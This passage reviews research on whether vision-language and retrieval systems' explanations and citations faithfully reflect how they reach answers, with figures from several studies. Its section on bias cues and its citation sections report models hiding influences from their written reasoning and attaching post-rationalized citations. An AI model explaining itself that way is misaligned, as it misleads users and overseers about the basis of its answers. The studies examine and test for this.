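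A generated explanation can be convincing even when it draws little on the picture. RVT, a system that wrote explanations with the language model GPT-2, received little information from the picture but scored 62.8, higher than two systems that used the picture more directly (59.2 and 60.1). A model can learn that "a person is riding a surfboard on a wave" is a good explanation for "surfing", then write it even when the picture shows a surfing dog.

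The method also ignores explanations of wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues rate only explanations for correct answers, and their overall score for a system is

overall score = (accuracy on the questions) × (average explanation rating)

This is equivalent to scoring every explanation of a wrong answer as zero. That makes sense if the goal is to help users accept correct answers. But if the goal is to measure faithfulness, it discards some of the most useful explanations, such as one that accurately shows that the system mistook a hydrant for a postbox.

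Crowd-workers saw the answer options before they wrote the A-OKVQA rationales used as targets, so a system that learns to imitate those rationales learns how people defend an answer they already have.

Schwenk and colleagues also measured how much the rationales help the GPV-2 model. It scored 40.7% without a rationale and 51.7% with one. When they replaced the answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the rationale, the score fell to 43.9%, a loss of 7.8 of the 11 points gained. Part of that loss may be due to the unfamiliar placeholder, but the result suggests that an explanation can raise accuracy mostly by containing the answer.

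### RExC: facts alone or a written explanation

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, built a system called RExC that explains before it answers. The hospital example comes from their work. RExC follows five steps:

1. It selects the parts of the picture and text that seem most important.
2. It passes them to a separate network, which produces short pieces of commonsense knowledge called snippets.
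3. It selects the most relevant snippets.
4. It writes an explanation from them.
5. It predicts the answer from the explanation and the original input.

A network trained on commonsense facts generates the snippets rather than looking them up in a database, where a search may find nothing. When Majumder and colleagues used ConceptNet instead on one text-only task, it returned no facts for 23% of the examples.

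They also built a version that displays its selected snippets instead of writing an explanation, which makes it possible to compare the snippets with an explanation written from them. The raters used Kayser and colleagues' scale and again judged only explanations of correct answers. The table covers VCR and e-SNLI-VE. In e-SNLI-VE, the system decides whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence.

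| Text shown to the raters | VCR | e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 95.8 | 90.6 |
| RExC's explanation and its snippets | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| RExC's explanation | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Snippets alone | 78.9 | 79.8 |
| Explanation written from retrieved facts | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Explanation written without added knowledge | 75.1 | 75.5 |

On both visual tasks, the snippets scored only two points below the written explanations and higher than explanations from earlier systems that had learned from human examples. Majumder and colleagues nevertheless argue that facts alone are generally not enough, because a knowledge source may not contain all the reasoning behind an answer. Their argument is supported by one of their text-only tasks, in which the system had to choose which of two sentences defied common sense. The snippets scored 65.8 and the written explanations 87.3, perhaps because a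 true fact may not be enough to show what is absurd about a sentence.

The small gap on the visual tasks may not hold for facts from an ordinary database. RExC's knowledge network generates its snippets from the picture, so they can fit the scene better than a stored fact could. The ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. Human explanations for VCR scored 95.8 here but 77.3 in Kayser and colleagues' study, so scores are comparable only within a single study.

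Displaying the snippets removes one step in which the displayed text can diverge from the basis of the answer, an advantage for faithfulness that the ratings do not measure. Accuracy was slightly lower than the full system's on VCR, at 79.2% compared with 79.5%, and fell from 80.8% to 78.8% on e-SNLI-VE.

Majumder and colleagues tested whether the snippets mattered by removing the selected ones and retraining the system. Accuracy on VCR fell by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 points when random snippets were removed. On e-SNLI-VE, the losses were 27 and 10 points. The large drops from removing selected snippets are hard to reconcile with the results for a version of RExC with no added knowledge, which scored 69.8% on VCR, about 10 points below the full system, and 79.4% on e-SNLI-VE, only 1.4 points below it. Perhaps the unselected snippets left in the removal test led the system to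 wrong answers, in which case the drop overstates how much it needed the selected ones.

Majumder and colleagues tested the written explanations by disturbing the input. When they added random noise to the system's internal representation of the input, the answers and explanations became unreliable at about the same noise level. Removing the features most important to the answer also damaged the explanation, and vice versa. They present passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness, but not as proof of it. A system could pass both even if it derived its answer and explanation separately from the same features. A more direct test would keep the input fixed, change the explanation and see whether the answer changes.

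### Retrieved facts and explanations as help for small models

*NLKI* (Dutta, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared how much facts and explanations help three small VLMs, each with at most 240 million parameters, answer questions. A retriever searched 1.5 million commonsense facts. A much larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then wrote an explanation from the retrieved facts, captions and a list of objects in the picture. The small VLM received this explanation with the picture and question.

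The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of the small VLMs, FLAVA. CRIC is a large set of automatically generated questions that take common sense to answer.

| Text added to the question | A-OKVQA | CRIC | e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.07 | 73.11 | 79.93 |
| One retrieved fact | 32.68 | 71.36 | 79.59 |
| Llama's explanation | 47.85 | 75.02 | 81.54 |
| Human explanation | 72.65 | 82.36 | 93.04 |
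| Explanation by Llama after seeing the correct answer | 90.03 | 97.34 | 98.11 |

The retrieved fact slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets. With five facts, the accuracy of ViLT, another of the small VLMs, fell from 72.99% to 38.30% on CRIC. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant and disconnected facts that distract the model. Llama's explanations raised accuracy on every dataset, and by almost 15 points on A-OKVQA.

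The explanation probably influenced many of FLAVA's answers on A-OKVQA, but it may not fully account for them. Llama has far more parametric knowledge than FLAVA, so it may work out the answer from the captions and include it in the explanation, leaving FLAVA only to copy it. The explanation would then be faithful about FLAVA's last step but would not show how Llama reached the answer, which may not have depended on the retrieved facts.

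The facts made Llama's explanations for CRIC more similar to human ones, raising the average similarity in meaning from 57.01 to 60.17. Dutta and colleagues do not report how accurate the small VLMs were with explanations written without the facts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in accuracy came from the facts and how much from Llama.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Explanations written with knowledge of the correct answer helped FLAVA the most, even more than human ones. Yet Dutta and colleagues found that 51% of a sample of 1,500 contained invented or irrelevant details, such as apples in a picture that had none. The figure was 18.5% for explanations written without the answer. FLAVA benefited from explanations that gave away the answer, whether or not the rest was true.

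### StaR-KVQA: paths without a knowledge graph

*Implicit-Knowledge Visual Question Answering with Structured Reasoning Traces* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents StaR-KVQA, a system that does not use retrieval. It trains a VLM to write two paths, one for the picture and one for the text, and an explanation before each answer. For a question about a dog's breed, the picture path might lead from the dog's colour to its coat length and size, and the text path might then lead from its size to a breed group and a breed.

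These look like the inference paths that other systems find in knowledge graphs, but the VLM writes them itself. They list kinds of information, such as "dog.size", without giving values. The links don't come from stored facts that a user could check.

To create training examples, the original VLM generates several pairs of paths for each question, with an explanation for each pair. It then selects the pair and explanation that seem most coherent and most likely to support an answer. Wen and colleagues add the correct answer from the dataset and train the VLM to reproduce the whole sequence. Their selection formula does not use the correct answer, so some examples could combine that answer with reasoning that supports a wrong one. Training on such examples would teach the VLM to give answers that need not follow from its reasoning.

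The method raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter VLM from 75.74% to 91.51% on OK-VQA and from 71.61% to 82.82% on FVQA. Training on the answers alone raised the OK-VQA score only to 76.36%. This is good evidence that the traces (the paths and explanations) improve training. It does not show that the trace written for a new question determines the answer, because the training may have improved the VLM in other ways.

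One of Wen and colleagues' own comparisons adds to this doubt. When they chose training traces at random instead of selecting the best, the same VLM scored slightly higher than before, with 91.76% on OK-VQA and 84.55% on FVQA. Selecting the best traces therefore did not improve this VLM's accuracy, and may have reduced it. With random traces, however, a Llama model fell from 90.01% to 72.17% on OK-VQA, so how much the traces contribute evidently varies by model.

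A weak argument can also receive a high score. In one example, the picture shows a ship numbered L3005 in a port, and the question asks which sea it is in. StaR-KVQA identifies the ship as *Sir Galahad*, recalls that it sank near the Falkland Islands, and infers that the picture shows the Atlantic. But the place where a ship sank is little evidence of where it was photographed afloat in port. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the same ship but placed it at an Iraqi port connected to the Persian Gulf, which fits the dry landscape in the picture much better.

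The dataset counts "Atlantic" as correct because four of the ten recorded answers are "atlantic". The others are "dock of red sea", "kamchatka" and "philippine", so the annotators were probably guessing. StaR-KVQA gave two answers, "atlantic, pacific". If the scoring accepts a list when one item matches, some of StaR-KVQA's advantage over other models may come from giving more than one answer.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they encouraged faithfulness without enforcing it, and that some explanations may not match the paths. Their format would make faithfulness easy to test directly. A researcher could replace the Falkland Islands with an island group in another ocean, let the VLM continue from there, and see whether it still answers "Atlantic".

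### Changing what the explanation mentions

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) ran a test of this kind on pictures. They asked five VLMs 120 questions from OK-VQA and, after each answer, asked which visual feature had led to it. A language model turned the explanation into instructions for an image editor, which changed that feature and left the rest alone. For example, if the explanation for "doctor" mentioned a stethoscope, the editor might replace it with headphones. The VLM then answered the same question about the new picture and again explained its answer.

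A judging model gave one point if the new answer was consistent with the change and one if the new explanation reflected it. The score for each feature is

score = (point for the answer) × (point for the explanation)

so a VLM had to pass both parts. The averages ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the best of these models therefore failed about a third of the time, although its explanations came directly after its answers in the same conversation.

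These scores are approximate. When a different language model wrote the edits and judged the results, Gemini's score fell to 0.555, which closed about half the gap to the lowest-scoring model. A model can also fail the test when its explanation is accurate. A man with headphones instead of a stethoscope may still be wearing a white coat, so "doctor" remains a reasonable answer even if the stethoscope contributed to the original one. The same problem arises when researchers remove a passage, since either of two causes can be enough to produce the answer.

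Ding and colleagues changed visual features, not retrieved facts, so their scores do not measure how faithfully VLMs report the knowledge they use. Their method would be easy to apply to any retrieved fact that an explanation cites.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

An explanation may also omit something that affected the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested for this by adding misleading cues to questions and checking whether VLMs mentioned them in their written reasoning. The questions asked which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint naming one of the options or asterisks around an option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object.

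Each question had one version in which the cue pointed to the correct answer and another in which it pointed to the wrong one. If a VLM was right in the first version and wrong in the second, the cue had probably changed the model's answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, then classified the VLM's reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or did not mention it.

Most of the VLMs, including some that had learned to reason by imitating written examples, almost never reported relying on the cues. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers, reported this much more often. Even these models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and rarely mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

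Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar pattern with cues they had not added. When VLMs classified birds as water birds or land birds, the background influenced their answers, and they often gave it as a reason. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, the celebrity's gender influenced their answers, and many mentioned gender in their reasoning, but none gave it as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models tend to report an influence when it seems a reasonable basis for the answer. If so, written reasoning is least informative about influences that seem unreasonable, which users would most want to know about.

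Some of the reasoning contradicted the final answer. One VLM wrote that a door was closer to the camera than a refrigerator, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. These contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they can be a sign that something outside the stated reasoning affected the result. They were less common with visual cues, which makes the influence of those cues harder to detect.

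None of these questions involved retrieved knowledge. A retrieved passage is a more respectable reason for an answer than a thick box, so if models do favour reasonable-sounding explanations, they may rarely hide a passage's influence and may instead credit a passage that had no effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues' test would not detect this error, because it covers only cues that changed the answer. To find it, a researcher would have to take explanations that credit a passage, remove or alter the passage, and count how often the answer and the stated reason both stay the same.

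## Citations to retrieved sources

A citation ties one sentence of a written explanation to one passage or picture, rather than crediting retrieved text in general. Suppose a system answers "Firefighting", adds that people use hydrants to fight fires, and cites the second passage it retrieved. Most users will take the citation to mean that the passage supports the sentence, which they can check by reading the passage. They will probably also assume that the system took the sentence from that passage, but reading it cannot confirm this.

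### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give these two properties separate names. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual term for producing answers from retrieved material.) They write about text-only systems. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if it meets three conditions:

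- The document is one of those that the system retrieved for the model.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

In one example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One retrieved document states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalized and wrong. The first two cases produce the same text, so a reader cannot distinguish them by comparing the answer with the documents.

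The second condition makes this definition narrower than the usual one, under which an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. If a model misreads a warning that hydrant water is unsafe to drink, answers "drinking" and cites the warning, the citation correctly identifies the source of the answer. Wallat and colleagues would still not call it faithful, because the warning does not support the answer.

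How a system produces its citations affects how far they can be trusted. Some systems write an answer first and then search for sources. Others retrieve documents, write an answer from them, and then run an independent search for something to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider both kinds unfaithful by design. A third kind writes the answer and the citations with the retrieved documents in its input, so its citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

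### Planting words in a passage

Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the third kind, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. It answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without factual context to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A model that cites the altered passage for that phrase is probably choosing citations by matching words instead of by where it found the information.

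Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is based on this result. But the 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, not a share of the citations it gives in ordinary use. It also comes from a single model, and only from cases in which the second answer repeated the original phrase. Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing added.

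Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison. They used a smaller text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stricter procedure:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers choose a sentence, copy four consecutive words from it, and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. They always take the four words with the most characters.
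3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input, and the researchers check which passage the matching sentence now cites.

One question asks who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input, unchanged.

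To find out how much of this the planted words caused, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

When the model had retrieved the passage but not cited it, the second term is zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always chose the most probable next word, it would repeat its original answer. When the passage comes from a different question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the second term, and found that the model cited such passages 0.2% of the time.

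The subtraction matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On NQ, Khan and Bhuyan selected 69 such passages, so the model's citation rate without any planted words was 100%. The model cited 58 of them (84%) somewhere in its second answer, which would make post-rationalization look rampant without the subtraction. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the rate was 13%.

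The table shows the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as percentages of the sentences tested.

| Dataset | Planted in a retrieved passage it had not cited | Planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Across the first three datasets, which all use Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference accounts for its lower rate.

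These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies differ in more than the model they tested. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage without dropping the original, while Qwen could cite only one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every sentence, whether or not the second answer repeated the planted words.

They then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The training brought no clear improvement. For Search-R1 and ReSearch, the change ranged from 1.6 points better to 4.3 points worse across datasets, with no statistically significant differences. R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, but significantly so only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9% compared with 2.9%.

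Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward, which is the same for a right answer whichever passage the agent cites. Their test could have detected a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is possible. They also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, which kept the comparison fair but was unfamiliar to the agents. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates do not cover quite the same questions.

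### What a moved citation proves

The second citation in the Ledger example is plainly incorrect, because passage 4 is about a television episode and the four planted words end before the name of the role. It is harder to say whether the citation is also unfaithful. The model may have read Ledger's name at the end of passage 4 and used it, in which case the citation reflects a real influence. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a related objection, that citing passage 4 could count as following instructions, since they had told the model to use only the passages and the model's words were in passage 4 after the planting. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits.

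A moved citation proves even less about the original one, because the model wrote its first answer from a different input and may well have taken Ledger's name from passage 1. The test does show that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, so its citation of passage 1 is weak evidence that it relied on what passage 1 says.

A citation that stays in place does not prove faithfulness either. A model that has stored in its parameters who played the Joker could compare its answer with all five passages, reject the one with the broken-off sentence, and cite the article about Ledger every time. It would pass the planting test even though every citation was post-rationalized. The 14.0% on NQ could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of post-rationalized citations.

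Wallat and colleagues describe another requirement that bears more directly on the original citation. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, a faithful system should change its answer or base it on something else, such as another document or its memory. If passage 1 were edited to name a different actor and the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, the new citation would be inaccurate and the original one would look doubtful too. This test has the same limits as the experiments with contradictory passages.

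Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. That would probably make citations more accurate. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the ends of passages, without relying more on the passages it cites.

Neither study used pictures, and the studies of citation in visual systems discussed below do not report a planting test. The test would be easy to adapt to these systems. For example, someone could copy a few words from an answer about Mukden Palace into a passage about the Forbidden City, or into the caption of an unrelated photograph.

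### Support from text and from pictures

Research on citation in visual systems mostly measures correctness. Song, Park and Kim (2026), in *MAVIS*, collected questions about pictures from the forum site Reddit, such as what a metal gear assembly is for. A VLM answers each question in a paragraph and cites retrieved documents, some of which are texts and some pictures. Another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether the cited documents support each sentence fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). From these judgments, Song and colleagues calculate two scores:

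recall = average, over all sentences, of the support from the cited documents together

precision = average, over all sentences, of the mean support from each cited document separately

If a sentence about hydrants cites one passage that fully supports it and another about giraffes, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. GPT-4.1's scores correlated well with human scores (0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision). The table combines recall and precision into a single percentage for each of the four VLMs, all older models.

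| VLM | Only texts retrieved | Only pictures retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 66.7 | 17.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.9 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.1 | 53.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 37.1 | 62.1 |

Every model's citations gave much weaker support when the documents were pictures than when they were texts. The gap widened when both kinds were available. Averaged over the four models, citation precision then fell from 46.9% to 26.8% for pictures, but only from 75.2% to 71.9% for texts.

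Song and colleagues raised precision for pictures from 26.8% to 56.0%, again as judged against the original pictures, by adding a step. The VLM first writes down what each document contains, without access to the question or the user's picture, and then answers from these notes.

A likely reason is that a model with the question in its input interprets a retrieved picture to fit the answer it is about to give, which is close to post-rationalization. Notes written without the question cannot be tailored in this way. Better support still doesn't show that the answer came from the cited documents, because the model can add facts from memory when it turns the notes into an answer, then cite whichever document agrees.

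A wrong citation does not prove that the model ignored the right source. *MMLONGCITE* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 VLMs on 2,280 questions about long collections of pages, pictures and video frames, with each item numbered for citation. It describes its measure as "faithfulness", but its scores, too, reflect how well the cited items support the answer. Small models often answered correctly but cited badly. On questions that combine several sources, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 40.2 out of 100 for its answers and 9.9 for its citations. Some of those answers may have come from memory, since many of the questions are about subjects in Wikipedia.

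Memory is a less likely explanation for another result from Zhou and colleagues. They asked questions about long documents with 16 pages combined into each image, but still required the number of the individual page. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model's citation score fell from 56.9 to 20.7, while its answer score fell only from 65.0 to 54.8. Details of a particular document are hard to know in advance, so the model was probably still reading the right page in many cases but failing to match it to its number.

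When MiMo-VL-7B-RL wrote out its reasoning before answering questions with several sources, its answer score rose from 61.6 to 67.8. It also cited slightly better sources, with citation precision rising from 56.4 to 59.4, but it left more of its answer without adequate support, with citation recall falling from 52.8 to 44.6.

### Citing part of a picture

A citation to a whole picture can leave the user searching for the relevant detail. *From Scenes to Elements* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents GranuRAG, a system that uses smaller units to describe photographs of historic buildings in Macau. A detector marks regions that may contain architectural elements, such as a pediment or a carved emblem. A VLM compares each region with the elements listed for that building and discards any region that matches none. The system then retrieves a description of each matched element, and the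 VLM writes about the building from the photograph and these descriptions.

Chen and colleagues score the citations with three measures:

attribution precision = (cited elements that the system identified in the picture) / (all cited elements)

attribution recall = (identified elements that the text cites) / (all identified elements)

unsupported-claim rate = (sentences not based on any element) / (all sentences)

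The table compares each VLM given the full list of the building's elements with the same VLM in GranuRAG.

| VLM and system | Precision | Recall | Unsupported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full list | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, GranuRAG | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-VL-Max, full list | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-VL-Max, GranuRAG | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The precision of 0.99 means that the text seldom mentions elements beyond those that GranuRAG itself identified, but it does not measure whether GranuRAG identified them correctly. If GranuRAG mistakes a niche for a window and then writes about the window, the citation still counts as precise. In a separate test against human labels, GPT-4o's precision at identifying elements was only 0.70.

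The unsupported-claim rate, the share of sentences with no supporting element, was 53% even in the best case. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that their design ensures that every claim traces back to a region and a retrieved description. Some of the unsupported sentences may be harmless remarks about a building's general style, and others may be facts about a famous church that the VLM learned in training.

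A system can also cite an exact area of an image by drawing a box around it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCite-RL* that the box may not mark what the answer was based on. In one kind of failure, a model answers with a number and draws the box around a matching number in an unrelated part of the page. A hurried user would see the number in the box and accept the answer.

Their system, MCite-RL, tries to give the answer and the box a common source. It retrieves an image of a page, crops it in steps until only the most relevant part remains, and then produces the answer and the box together. In training, it earns rewards for finding the right page early, for answering correctly, for keeping the evidence inside its last crop, and for placing the final box well. The last reward is

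overlap = (area shared by the box and the correct region) / (area covered by either one)

A box around the whole page would contain all the evidence but score poorly, because it would also cover everything else. The table shows how a VLM with seven billion parameters performed on a set of Wikipedia pages when Zhao and colleagues left out some of the rewards.

| Rewards in training | Correct answers (%) | Average overlap (%) |
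|---|---|---|
| All | 60.00 | 36.05 |
| None for citations | 54.20 | 20.56 |
| None for answers | 53.20 | 41.65 |

Unlike the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested, this agent received a reward for good citations, and its citations improved. Its answers improved too, which suggests that finding the right region helped it answer. In one example about a political movement in the Indian region of Jharkhand, the version without citation rewards cropped the page's footer and gave the wrong names, while the full version found the relevant paragraph and answered correctly. But the version without answer rewards placed its boxes most accurately of the three and gave the fewest correct answers, so locating evidence and using it are partly separate skills.

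Overlap measures only position, so Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the area inside each box was enough to support the answer. The box was rated as sufficient for 44.8% of the responses, up from 22.8% for a similar system without citation rewards. Since 60% of the answers were correct, at least a quarter of the correct ones had a box that did not adequately support them.

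Producing the answer and the box in one step does not ensure that the answer came from the box. The VLM could recall the names of the leaders, then find them on the page, and still earn the full reward. Covering the boxed area and asking again would help show whether the answer depended on it.

### Citations added after the reasoning

Some systems fill in missing citations once the reasoning is complete. Rao, Raza and Ramachandram (2026), in *CaVe-VLM-CoT*, describe one that works in five stages:

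1. A language model turns the question into search queries.
2. A retriever searches a collection of science lectures and the web.
3. A VLM called the solver writes its reasoning and an answer from the picture, the question and the retrieved passages, with citations where it can give them.
4. A "citation injector" compares each uncited claim with the passages and adds a citation if one matches well enough.
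5. A larger VLM called the verifier checks every cited claim against its source.

The injector is a small ranking model that scores how well a passage matches a claim and adds a citation when the score is above 0.4. Suppose the solver writes from memory, without a citation, that hydrants supply water for fighting fires. If one of the retrieved passages is about hydrants, the injector attaches that passage's number. This citation is useful because the user can check the fact against a source that probably supports it.

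The injector receives only the finished text and the passages, so the citation number it adds is not evidence of where the sentence came from. The number would be the same whether or not the solver used that passage. The passage was in the solver's input and may have influenced the sentence, but the injector cannot determine whether it did.

The added number can even hide useful information. Rao and colleagues instruct the solver to leave out a citation rather than invent one, and to begin claims from its own knowledge with the words "From domain knowledge". A sentence without a citation may therefore be one that the solver wrote from memory. Once the injector adds a number to that sentence, the user cannot distinguish it from one that the solver cited itself. A system could avoid this by showing the added citations in a different colour and labelling them as supporting sources found afterwards.

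Rao and colleagues make a better case for the last stage. They argue that a check should do more than label a claim as unsupported, because the system can still look for better evidence. When the verifier finds a serious problem, it returns the faulty claim, the type of error, what the cited source contains, and a suggestion for the next search. The system then searches again and writes new reasoning, for up to three attempts in all. Unlike a citation added afterwards, the new passages can affect the next answer because the solver receives them before it writes.

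The table shows the results on 1,000 questions from ScienceQA. A step counts as supported if a separate language model labels it as implied by one of the retrieved passages.

| System | Correct answers (%) | Supported reasoning steps (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 73.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Solver with retrieval | 70.4 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| Full system | 87.1 | 40.8 | 54.3 |

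Retrieval alone slightly lowered accuracy, but the full system raised it by 16.7 points. Rao and colleagues added the injector and the verifier together, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the better citations. Citation precision is also a generous measure, because a text passage that neither supports nor contradicts a claim earns half a mark, and a citation to a picture counts as precise if a picture with that number exists.

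The higher accuracy must come mainly from the verifier stage, because the injector does not change answers. With a smaller verifier, the gain was only 4.3 points. Rao and colleagues credit the additional searches, but the verifier also gives its own answer, which can override the solver's. The verifier has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as the solver, so some of the gain may come from knowledge stored in the verifier. Where that knowledge determined the final answer, the solver's cited reasoning would not explain it. Running the verifier alone on the same questions would show how large this effect could be.

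Even in the full system, the retrieved passages supported only 40.8% of the reasoning steps, although 87.1% of the answers were correct. Rao and colleagues infer that many correct answers rest on parametric knowledge. About half of the questions include a picture, so some of the unsupported steps may instead be descriptions of the picture, which no lecture could confirm. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the search found a passage close to the correct answer for only about 8% of the questions. The system still answered 55.2% of them correctly, and the passages supported 15.3% of its steps.
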